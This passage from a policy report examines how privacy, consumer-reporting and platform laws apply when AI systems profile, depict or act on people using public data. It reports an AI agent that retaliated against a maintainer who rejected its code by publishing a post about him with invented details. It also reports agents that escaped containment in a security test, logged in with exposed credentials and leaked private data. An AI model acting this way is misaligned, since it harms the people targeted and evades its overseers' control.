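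For the same reason, Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this kind of misuse. They think limits on bulk access to user data and better detection of scraping might help, though such limits would hardly affect an agent that looks up one person. Refusals and instructions mainly protect people from careless companies, and do much less to stop someone who builds a system in small steps or runs an open-weight model.

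One modest defence worked. Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers send erasure requests to the websites that had exposed them, using the agent's report as evidence. The sites removed the original pages, and the copies disappeared too. The volunteers could make specific requests only because they had seen the report.

### Who took part

Researchers can score these systems only on people whose identities are already known, and such people are unusual. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names. Wen and Li's subjects had introduced themselves to strangers on Reddit and posted links to their own pages. The volunteers in Chen and colleagues' audits had agreed to be investigated. Someone hiding from a violent former partner, for example, probably writes less and more carefully. Testing the systems on people in hiding would mean unmasking them, which no responsible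 researcher would do.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably too high for ordinary users. They argue that their low rate of wrong guesses should still hold, because a well-calibrated system gives no answer when it has little evidence. That is plausible for their system, but calibration can easily fail. Wen and Li found that when DeepSeek-V4 Flash reported very high confidence, it was right 99% of the time with web search and 55% of the time without it. The chances of finding a typical pseudonymous person and of naming the wrong one are therefore both uncertain.

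The tests may also understate what a determined person could do. Wen and Li limited each agent to ten searches per interview, and Chen and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old.

### A fact that nobody published

Meera might also write under a username on an open forum for people with a chronic illness. The letting company's AI agent notices that the writer's job, city and hobbies match hers and adds the illness to her profile. Meera wrote the posts and submitted the application herself, but nobody ever published that the account is hers. In India, the exclusion for public data may cover the posts, but whether it covers the link depends on how courts treat inferences. EU law would treat the link as health data, and a large company in California would have to show it to her on request.

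*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) calls this type of problem compositional privacy harm. It occurs when three conditions hold: each step is lawful on its own, the harm requires every step, and the result breaks the norms of the setting where the person first shared the information. In the paper's example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about a past diagnosis. She tells a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return. Later, the chatbot helps her with an insurance form and, from memory, mentions regular hospital check-ups. The insurer's software then rates her as a higher risk. An auditor who examined the chatbot or the insurer separately would find nothing wrong.

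Whether the first condition holds depends on the country. Under the GDPR, matching Meera to the account would probably be unlawful on its own, so existing law could address the chain. The harm is compositional mainly where the law exempts the public inputs, because regulators there have no reason to examine the reading or the matching.

Wrong matches also cause problems for exemptions that depend on who published the data. If the agent attributes a stranger's posts about an illness to Meera, an exclusion for data that people make public about themselves does not cover that entry in her file, because she did not write the posts. The company usually cannot check the match except by asking her, and she then has to convince it that an anonymous account is not hers.

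## Meta's Muse Image and Grok: turning public photos into new images

Besides inferring things about a person that she never published, AI can turn a photo she did publish into a picture of something that never happened. In July 2026 Meta let people make such pictures from strangers' Instagram accounts, then withdrew the option after three days. Half a year earlier, users of the social network X had done far more harm with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

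### The tagging feature in Muse Image

Meta launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026 in its Meta AI chatbot, Instagram Stories and WhatsApp. One feature let users type @ and the name of any adult's public Instagram account to generate images from that account's photos. The original announcement, quoted in Turner's *Meta Faces Backlash Over AI Tool Using Instagram Profile Pictures*, suggested using the feature for event invitations and personalised graphics. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, a CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute, and the colleague did not know until someone told her.

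Meta switched the feature on by default for adults with public accounts and excluded private accounts and those of under-18s. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify people when someone used their photos. To opt out, an account owner had to find the "Sharing and reuse" menu and turn off one switch for posts and another for reels.

It was unclear which photos the switches protected. Fstoppers' *Meta Just Made Your Public Instagram Photos Fair Game for AI* quotes a Meta support page saying that changes "only apply to future media", which would have left years of old photos available unless the owner deleted them or made the account private. Ticong's (2026) *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* describes the switches as blocking any future use, though pictures that people had already made with the tool would remain.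 People who appeared in someone else's photos had no switch, and Meta did not explain how the tool treated a child in an adult's public post.

In its defence, Meta said it gave account owners control and had built in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Critics objected to the opt-out default. An analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Washington Examiner that Meta should have asked first because this was a new use of photos people had been posting for years (*Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*, 2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users to opt out (*Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, The Straits Times, 2026).

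On 10 July, Meta added a note to its announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that Meta did not disclose how many pictures people made or whose accounts they used.

Meta removed only the tagging feature. Muse Image still accepts uploaded photos, so a user can save a picture from somebody's public page and upload it, which takes perhaps a minute longer. The removal also didn't change the training data. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the EU, lists publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts among the model's sources. A user who objected to the generated images may not have known about the training, which the Cologne court had declined to stop a year earlier.

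Regulators do not appear to have opened a case over the tagging feature, which lasted only three days and, according to Outlook Business' *Meta's Muse AI Explained*, never reached India. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, attributes the reversal to criticism from users and organisations. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had earlier dealt with Meta over a different product, the Muse AI agent. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to Meta about the company's legal duties before the November launch, and that Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme.

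### What people did with Grok

In late December 2025, X added a feature that let people alter photos by asking Grok. Users soon found that it would turn ordinary pictures of real people, including those in strangers' posts, into sexualised ones without the subjects' consent. Most of those pictured were women and girls, and some were children.

*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) puts the total in the millions, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. "At least" is too strong, because the second figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that examined a sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result to cover eleven days. Even a much lower number would be serious, because each image shows a real child.

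Muse Image and Grok both started from photos that anyone could open. Meta tried to block sexual pictures of real people, while Grok at first often made them on request. The two also differed in how the results were published. With Grok, a stranger could take the photo, alter it and circulate the result on the same platform, where the victim's friends and colleagues might see it, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) explains in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

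On 9 January 2026, X first responded by limiting Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the volume of abuse but still let subscribers carry it out. Within a week, it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such requests in countries where they were illegal. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit pictures still on the Grok platform.

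### The investigations

The EU is using two laws. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create. On 3 December Vergnolle was still describing the investigation as a test for the Commission. She argues that the Act should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

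The second law is the GDPR, under which X cannot defend itself by arguing that the photos were already public. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X because the company's EU base is in Dublin, opened an inquiry in February. According to *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026), a notice on the website of Malta's regulator, the IDPC, the inquiry concerns the use of Europeans' personal data, including children's, to create and publish these images.

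An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools also took effect in the first week of December 2026. Like the ban on untargeted face scraping, it applies whether or not the source photo was public.

In **the UK**, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. The ICO opened one into X and xAI in February. Ofcom's investigation was still open when Meta launched Muse Image. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom remained concerned about how X handles hate and terrorist material. Sharing intimate deepfakes was already a crime, and since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create or request one of an adult without consent.

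**India** relied on its rules for platforms. On 2 January 2026 MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry, gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about Grok and warned that it could lose its legal immunity for users' posts. X then blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to Indian officials. In February the government amended its IT Rules to require platforms to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful examples quickly. Outlook Business presents these rules as a response to Grok, though the ministry had published a draft in October 2025. India did not use its data protection Act because the Act's main duties do not apply yet.

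In **the United States**, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 23 November 2026. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. X responded with a long public statement on protecting children. The courts have not yet ruled.

Victims have brought their own suits. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on plaintiffs who allege that Grok made sexual images from photos taken of them as children. Dupré describes a case brought by three teenagers in Tennessee, in which the abusers had used one teenager's high school yearbook and homecoming photos.

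### The privacy regulators' joint statement

On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated imagery. They were reacting to image tools built into social networks, which people were using to make intimate or defamatory pictures of real people. The statement reminds companies that privacy law applies to these systems, and that making intimate images without consent is a crime in many countries. It expects organisations to:

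- build in strong safeguards against the misuse of personal information and the creation of harmful images, especially of children;
- be open about what their systems can do, which uses they allow and what happens to people who misuse them;
- give people an effective way to have harmful images removed, and respond quickly;
- protect children further, with information that children, parents and teachers can understand.

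These expectations apply whether or not the source photo was public. They also cover non-sexual images, such as a defamatory picture of a fully clothed person. But the statement creates no new duties, so each authority can enforce only its own law. The ICO (2026) promised to act against organisations that do not meet their obligations, and it can do so when the photos are public because British law covers them. India had no working data protection authority that could have signed the statement.

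### The laws that apply to an altered photo

In the table below, the pirate picture stands for a harmless-looking fake that someone made without asking, as Muse Image allowed.

| Kind of law | What it depends on | Pirate picture of a colleague | Sexualised picture of a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection that covers public photos (EU, UK) | Use of personal data | Company needs a legal basis | Company needs a legal basis and is very unlikely to have one |
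| Data protection that exempts public photos (India, California) | Who published the data | Unclear | Unclear |
| Intimate-image law | Sexual content without consent | Does not apply | Applies |
| Platform law | Illegal or seriously harmful content | Rarely applies | Applies |
| Publicity law | Commercial use of a likeness | Applies if used in advertising | Rarely applies |
| Consumer protection law | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Applies if the company misled its users | Basis of the Oregon and Virginia suits |

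Data protection law can apply to a company before anyone has made a harmful picture, because the company must justify its use of the photo in advance. Meta would have found it hard to rely on legitimate interest for the tagging feature, because someone who posted holiday photos in 2016 could not reasonably have expected strangers to put her into new scenes. The GDPR and India's Act both exempt purely personal or domestic use, so they often do not cover the person who types the request, which makes the company's own duties more important.

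Intimate-image laws apply regardless of the photo's source. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But the Act does not require image generators to refuse requests to create them. The state suits try to fill that gap by challenging the decision to release Grok with weak safeguards. Virginia's privacy law would probably have helped little, because it exempts public information.

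Publicity law gives people control over the commercial use of their name or likeness. In California, someone who knowingly uses a person's likeness in advertising without consent owes that person at least $750. Such a law would not have applied to the CNET reporter's pirate, but it would matter if an advertiser did the same. Meta announced that advertisers would get access to Muse Image within weeks. India has no publicity statute, but its courts protect "personality rights". In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred several websites and sellers from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, voice and image, including through AI. A person who isn't famous would find it harder to show that her face has commercial value.

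### What an exemption permits once the photo has changed

Public-data exemptions would let a company in India or California copy Meera's public portrait without asking her. In India, at least, the exemption would not cover a friend who appears in the photo but did not publish it.

It is as unclear whether India's section 3(c)(ii) covers an altered picture as whether it covers an inference, since Meera never published a picture of herself as a pirate. A brightened portrait shows only what she published, but a picture that puts her somewhere she has never been conveys something new and false about her, so a company would find it much harder to argue that it had simply used her photo. California's Attorney General has addressed inferences that a business uses to build a profile, but his reasoning is hard to apply to a picture made for fun.

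The exemption also gives no defence under other laws. Suppose the letting company's agent uses Meera's profile photo to generate a brochure showing her smiling on the balcony of one of its flats. In Lyon, the company would need her consent, because it has no other plausible legal basis under the GDPR. In Sacramento, the photo is exempt from the privacy statute, but she could sue over the use of her likeness. In India, she would have to argue that the new picture is protected data or that personality rights extend to ordinary people.

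She has the least legal protection if the picture is neither sexual nor commercial. Someone could generate an image of her drunk at a party that never took place and post it where her next landlord will look. Intimate-image and publicity laws would not apply, and privacy law might not either in a country that exempts public photos. She could still sue for defamation if the picture damaged her reputation, but she would first have to find out that it existed and who had made it.

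## Agents that act on public data about a person

Besides describing or depicting a person, an AI agent can use public data to rank her for a job, reject her application for a flat or publish an attack on her. Some laws apply to these acts regardless of where the data came from, so they still apply when the data falls under an exemption for public data. Two events in early 2026 illustrate the reach of these laws. In January, job applicants sued a company whose software scores candidates. In February, a coding agent researched a volunteer who had rejected its work and published an article attacking him.

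### Scoring job applicants

Eightfold AI sells hiring software to large employers such as Microsoft, PayPal and Chevron. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it in a California state court on behalf of everyone in their position. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs through web addresses that contained Eightfold's name, and did not get an interview.

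In the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers say they believe Eightfold assembles an applicant's résumé, information about her career from blogs, publications and conference pages, data on comparable employees elsewhere, and predictions about her personality and future. They also allege that it collected Kistler's social media profiles, location data and device activity.

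The evidence for these allegations varies. The plaintiffs say Eightfold's privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' site Stack Overflow as sources, and covers inferences about people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The allegation about Kistler's location data rests only on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to prove but cannot yet.

The software's "Match Score" runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The complaint reconstructs the method from a blog post by one of Eightfold's engineers:

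1. A language model compares the job description with the résumé by meaning, so that a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer can come out as similar.
2. Software calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the job titles the candidate may hold next, how likely she is to join such a company, and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and successful employees.
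3. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features into one prediction.

The plaintiffs say that employers usually read only the high-ranking applications. They argue that the law entitled them to see and dispute the reports before an employer used them. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that they do not claim the scores are biased. They also do not have to show that their own scores were wrong, which would be difficult because they have never seen them.

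### Whether a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970, covers much more than credit. It defines a "consumer report" as a communication by a "consumer reporting agency" about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, for use in deciding whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job, a rented home or certain other things. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

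Neither definition excludes public information. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, was worried about a company with files on 45 million people. The files included notes on their drinking and adultery, which came largely from conversations with neighbours. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission applied the Act to online sources as well. Spokeo, a people-search company, paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had not followed the Act when it sold recruiters profiles compiled partly from social networks.

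Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. It moved to dismiss the case in April, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In a July brief, it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, and argued that the Fair Credit Reporting Act "does not cover every party or software that touches consumer information" (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026)). The company also denies scraping social media, according to a law firm's note, Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

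A 2019 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, helps Eightfold. The court held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency even though lenders used its software to evaluate borrowers. It reasoned that the lenders did the evaluating and Fannie Mae only supplied the tool.

The plaintiffs can answer that Eightfold supplies data as well as a tool. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, similarly concluded in a circular that the Act could cover a company that scores workers for employers if the company uses data from other employers or public sources. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, so the court need not give it any weight, but the distinction between supplying data and supplying only a tool still makes sense.

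Much therefore depends on how Eightfold uses the outside data. If it uses the data only to train a general model, the score is an opinion on a résumé that the applicant submitted herself, which is hard to call a dossier. If it adds the data to each applicant's file, its product looks much more like an ordinary background check. The privacy policy suggests that Eightfold does this for at least some applicants, but the company disputes it. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that plausible allegations are true, so this dispute would matter most at a later stage.

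Whether the FCRA covers a score also depends on how it is used. In 2022 a federal court dismissed an FCRA claim about risk scores that shops used to decide whether to accept returned goods. The scores allegedly drew on social media, but they had no bearing on eligibility for credit, as Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022) explains. Eightfold cannot easily use that argument because the Act names employment as a covered purpose.

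TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter instead of courts applying a decades-old statute. A score that changes with every vacancy fits awkwardly into rules about files, but Congress defined agencies by what they do and was already worried about computerised data in 1970.

The case is now in the federal court for northern California, and the judge has apparently not ruled on the motion. Even if Eightfold wins, companies that supply hiring software may face other claims. In June 2026 another judge on that court let applicants pursue discrimination claims under California law against Workday, partly because the company allegedly designs and operates its screening tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s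 Motion*).

### Duties of accuracy and dispute

A company that is a consumer reporting agency has to:

- follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy";
- show people what it holds on them and where it came from, if they ask;
- investigate anything they dispute and correct it where necessary;
- leave out most adverse information that is more than seven years old, apart from criminal convictions.

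Employers who buy a report must also tell the applicant in a separate document that they will do so, and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, they must give her a copy. An agency or employer that wilfully breaks these rules owes each person affected between $100 and $1,000, and possibly punitive damages. A similar California statute sets a minimum of $10,000.

These duties work better for facts than for predictions. An applicant can show that she never worked for a company listed in her file, but it is unclear how she could prove that a score of 2.5 should have been 3. She can still dispute the inputs to the score, and agents that compile profiles from the open web make enough errors for that to be useful. The sources are most useful to her when an agent has confused her with someone else.

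The Act's main gap is that it regulates only reports that one party supplies to another. An employer that runs its own agent, and uses the findings only for its own decisions, is not an agency and has not bought a report from one. Now that an agent can investigate every applicant for a few dollars, employers have less reason to buy reports, and applicants lose the rights that come with those reports.

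### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which proposed changes become part of the software. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make part of the code faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project wanted a human to be responsible for contributions and had reserved that task for newcomers.

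The agent then published a post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice. He wrote on his blog that the agent had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and the wider web for personal information about him, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later published an apology. Nothing suggests that it used anything except public pages.

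About a week later, the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The operator called the project an experiment in contributing to scientific software. They claimed to have supervised the agent only through short messages, and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and push back against intimidation. Outsiders cannot verify this account. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely acted on its own, but he could not rule out that the operator had prompted it.

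The operator bears most of the responsibility in either case. Someone who orders an attack is responsible for it, and someone who gives an unsupervised agent a combative personality and a website takes a foreseeable risk. KC and colleagues argue that when an agent discloses something without being asked, responsibility should fall on whoever set the purposes and means of its activity, taking into account what they could foresee. GitHub, where Matplotlib's developers work, similarly holds the person who sets up a machine account responsible for what it does.

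The makers of the underlying models are harder to hold responsible. The operator reported switching between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent did. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this kind of fragmentation as the "many hands problem", in which rules that rely on each company to inform the next work badly because the relevant knowledge is scattered.

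Defamation law is the most plausible remedy, but an uncertain one. American courts usually treat a claim that someone is insecure or prejudiced as opinion, which the First Amendment protects. The invented details might be defamatory if they harmed Shambaugh's reputation, but he would have to identify the operator and prove fault. He does not appear to have sued.

Privacy law offers Shambaugh even less. California's privacy act regulates businesses, so it would not cover a hobbyist operator. India's Act would exclude much of the material because Shambaugh had published it himself. Nobody has publicly established where the operator lives, but if the operator were based in the EU, the GDPR would apply and Shambaugh could ask for correction or erasure, subject to the operator's freedom of expression.

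Shambaugh also worried that an employer's AI might find the post and report that he was prejudiced. He could dispute the claim under the FCRA if a background-check company repeated it, but probably not if the employer asked a chatbot directly.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap because it applies to a company's own software as well as a supplier's. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, put their case and contest the decision. Decisions based on special category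 data need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every result without reading it. EU regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. On that reasoning, a company like Eightfold could be making automated decisions under EU law if employers never look at candidates with low scores.

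People also have a right to an explanation. In 2025 the Court considered the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An agent that records how it uses data can meet this requirement more easily than one that outputs only a number.

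The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus. Under its original proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would remove the most obvious objection to many automated refusals, though the right to human review would remain.

The California rules on automated decisions that apply from 2027 set a similar test for human involvement, and they cover jobs and loans as well as housing. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who glances at a ranking would fail this test, but a company could pass it by having a trained manager spend a few minutes on each file, which might change very few outcomes.

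Unlike Article 22, the rules generally permit decisions by software alone, but people have the right to opt out or appeal. Separate California rules on AI in hiring, in force since October 2025, address discrimination and require employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years.

Other legislators have been slower. Colorado's original AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but in April a federal judge suspended its enforcement in a case brought by xAI, after the state joined a request to pause the proceedings (Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*). Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents will not qualify. Recruitment software does qualify, but the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

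### Knowing that it is a machine

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A narrower California law of 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

Neither rule would have helped Shambaugh much. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, and he cited this when he closed the proposal, but he did not know whose agent it was. A duty to disclose a responsible person would have been more useful, although it would also expose operators with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. A platform could reduce that risk by releasing the operator's identity only on a court order.

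### Personal and household use

Many agents work for private individuals, and privacy laws largely exempt individuals. The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. India's Act excludes personal data that an individual processes "for any personal or domestic purpose".

The Court of Justice reads the European exemption narrowly. In 2003 it held that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer whose web page about her colleagues mentioned that one of them had injured her foot, because she had published the page to an unlimited number of people. In 2014 it refused the exemption to a Czech man whose home security camera filmed a public footpath.

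India's wording may be broader, because it lacks the word "purely" and refers to the individual's purpose instead of the type of activity. Someone who published a file on a former partner out of spite could argue that spite is a personal purpose. An Indian court might well follow *Lindqvist*, but the text does not require it to.

Suppose Meera's neighbour who complained about noise asks his AI assistant to find out what it can about her. He would normally be the controller because he chooses the purpose, but in France the household exemption covers him if he keeps the results to himself. It would stop covering him if he posted them online, and probably also if he sent them to her letting company to influence its decision.

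Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for household processing, which includes the company that provides the assistant. The company is the controller for anything it does for its own purposes, such as keeping the conversation to train models. Whether it is also a controller for the search itself is less certain. KC and colleagues explain that this depends on who sets the purposes and essential means of the processing, regardless of how the contract labels the parties.

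The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Google is a controller when it lists results for a person's name, partly because the list gives users a structured overview of that person's life. This supports holding an assistant's provider responsible too, since the profile an assistant writes is even more structured. The provider can reply that a search engine indexes everybody in advance, while its assistant looks up one person only because a user asked.

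If the neighbour is the only controller, and he is exempt, Meera has nobody to send a request to about the search. If the provider is also a controller, she can ask it for the file and object. But the provider would then have to keep, or at least be able to find, records of its users' private questions about other people, which creates a privacy problem for the users.

### Data behind a login

An assistant is often useful because it has delegated access, meaning that a user lets it act through her own accounts to reach her email, her bank or a closed social media group. The personal data it finds there is not publicly available, even though the assistant can reach a closed group as easily as an open page.

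If Meera tells forty friends in a closed group that she is ill, one member's agent can read the post. The post does not count as public in India, California or the EU, so exemptions for public data do not apply. The household exemption may cover the friend whose agent reads the post, but it does not cover a letting company whose employee uses a personal account to look up applicants.

An agent that logs in to a website through a user's account may need the website's permission as well as the user's. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had collected data from Facebook through its users' accounts. The court held that the users' permission was not enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act once Facebook had told the company to stop. The result was the opposite in *hiQ*, which concerned public LinkedIn profiles that could be viewed without a login.

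In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet browser agent from accessing password-protected parts of Amazon on customers' behalf. An appeals court soon paused the order. Amazon argues that it may decide which software accesses its site, while Perplexity argues that customers may choose which agent acts for them. A rule that favoured Amazon would also let large websites exclude agents that compete with their own.

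An account does not become public because its password is exposed. KC and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got around their containment during a security test and logged in to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with exposed credentials they had found. The agents retrieved a small amount of private data, and some of them, without being asked, copied private data into a public place. An agent that logs in can thus make private data public, and anyone who later scrapes that data may see no sign of where it came from.

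Developers can reduce the problem by having an agent record how it obtained each item, and by keeping what it reads through a login separate from its web searches. Without that record, a sentence from a private group can end up in a profile beside one from a newspaper, and the reader cannot tell which the person meant to be public.

### Meera's rejection

The source of each item in Meera's profile matters much less under the rules on rejecting her than it did under the privacy laws.

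If software alone rejects a woman's rental application in Lyon, Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies, because losing a home is likely to affect her significantly enough. The company could argue that the contract made automation necessary, but an employee could read her payslips in a few minutes. If the software relied on an illness it inferred, the decision is unlawful in any case, since she has not explicitly consented to that use and no public interest requires it. She can demand an explanation and a human review. French law also forbids landlords to refuse tenants because of their health.

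In **Sacramento**, how the FCRA applies depends on who ran the agent. If a screening company supplied the profile, the letting company must tell her that it rejected her because of a report and name the supplier. She can then get a free copy and dispute the illness, the payment risk and the court listing that omits the outcome. Landlords, unlike employers, do not have to show her the report before they decide. California's statute on these reports also covers rented homes and requires written notice to the applicant within three days of the report being requested.

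If the letting company ran the agent itself, it has probably not supplied a report to anyone, so these duties would not apply. But letting companies often choose tenants on behalf of owners, and one that regularly passed profiles to owners for a fee might itself be a consumer reporting agency.

She may also have a discrimination claim. The federal Fair Housing Act forbids refusing a tenant because of a disability, and it protects people whom a landlord wrongly regards as disabled. If the supposed illness is serious enough to count as a disability, the company cannot defend itself by showing that the clinic post was public or that the agent guessed wrong. It could argue that it based its decision on the payment risk, and the agent's log might provide evidence for or against this.

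**India** has no counterpart to Article 22, and its Act bars decisions about individuals only when those processing the data rely on the research exemption in section 17(2)(b). A 2005 law lets people correct their credit reports, but it covers credit bureaus and the lenders that use them, not a profile that a letting company builds itself. Meera could still challenge the inferred illness under the Act, but she would first have to learn that an agent had rejected her, and no rule clearly requires the company to tell her.

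## Contextual integrity and the case for open data

In some countries Meera has no clear legal complaint about the search that the letting company's agent ran on her, but it can still feel wrong. Contextual integrity is the best-known attempt to explain that feeling. Helen Nissenbaum, a professor at Cornell Tech, developed it to show how someone can have a privacy interest in information that anyone may see. Defenders of open data think the feeling is a poor basis for law, because rules that block a letting company's access to public facts can also block access for journalists, researchers and new companies.

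### Five parameters and a test

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that watching people in public can be unjust if it breaks the rules that govern information in that part of social life. Privacy theorists used to infer that, because other shoppers can see what is in your trolley, you could not object if a company recorded the contents of every trolley and sold the list. Nissenbaum drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that each sphere of social life distributes goods by its own rules, so that money may buy a car but should not buy a vote. She argued that information has such rules too.

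Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets the theory out in four steps. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, which is different from secrecy, since there is nothing wrong with sharing as such. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context, such as health care, education or friendship. These norms may be laws or unwritten habits, and a full statement of one has five parameters:

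- the subject, whom the information is about (say, a patient);
- the sender (her doctor);
- the recipient (a specialist);
- the information type (her symptoms);
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information moves (in confidence).

If the doctor sold information about the same symptoms to an advertiser, the recipient and the transmission principle would change, and most people would object. The parameters also help identify smaller changes. For example, people can see a passer-by looking at them, but they cannot see who is watching a street camera's footage, even though any passer-by could have seen the same people.

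The fourth step is to evaluate the norms themselves. A new practice that departs from an established norm is suspect, but Nissenbaum does not condemn it automatically, because many new flows of information are useful. She compares how the old and new practices affect people's interests, ethical and political values such as fairness and free speech, and the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine, because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The same reasoning can also weigh against confidentiality, since passing a patient's data to public health officials may be right if it stops an infection from spreading.

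### Meera's court listing and clinic post

The agent changed nearly everything about the two items except the person they concern, and even she appears in a different role.

| | Court listing as published | Court listing as used | Clinic post as published | Clinic post as used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Party to a dispute | Applicant for a flat | Grateful patient | Applicant for a flat |
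| Sender | The court | The agent | Meera | The agent |
| Recipient | Anyone following the court's work | The letting company | The clinic and her readers | The letting company |
| Information type | Two names and a date | A prediction of late payment | Thanks | An illness |
| Transmission principle | Open, so that people can scrutinise the courts | Collected unannounced and scored | Offered freely | Collected unannounced and used against her |

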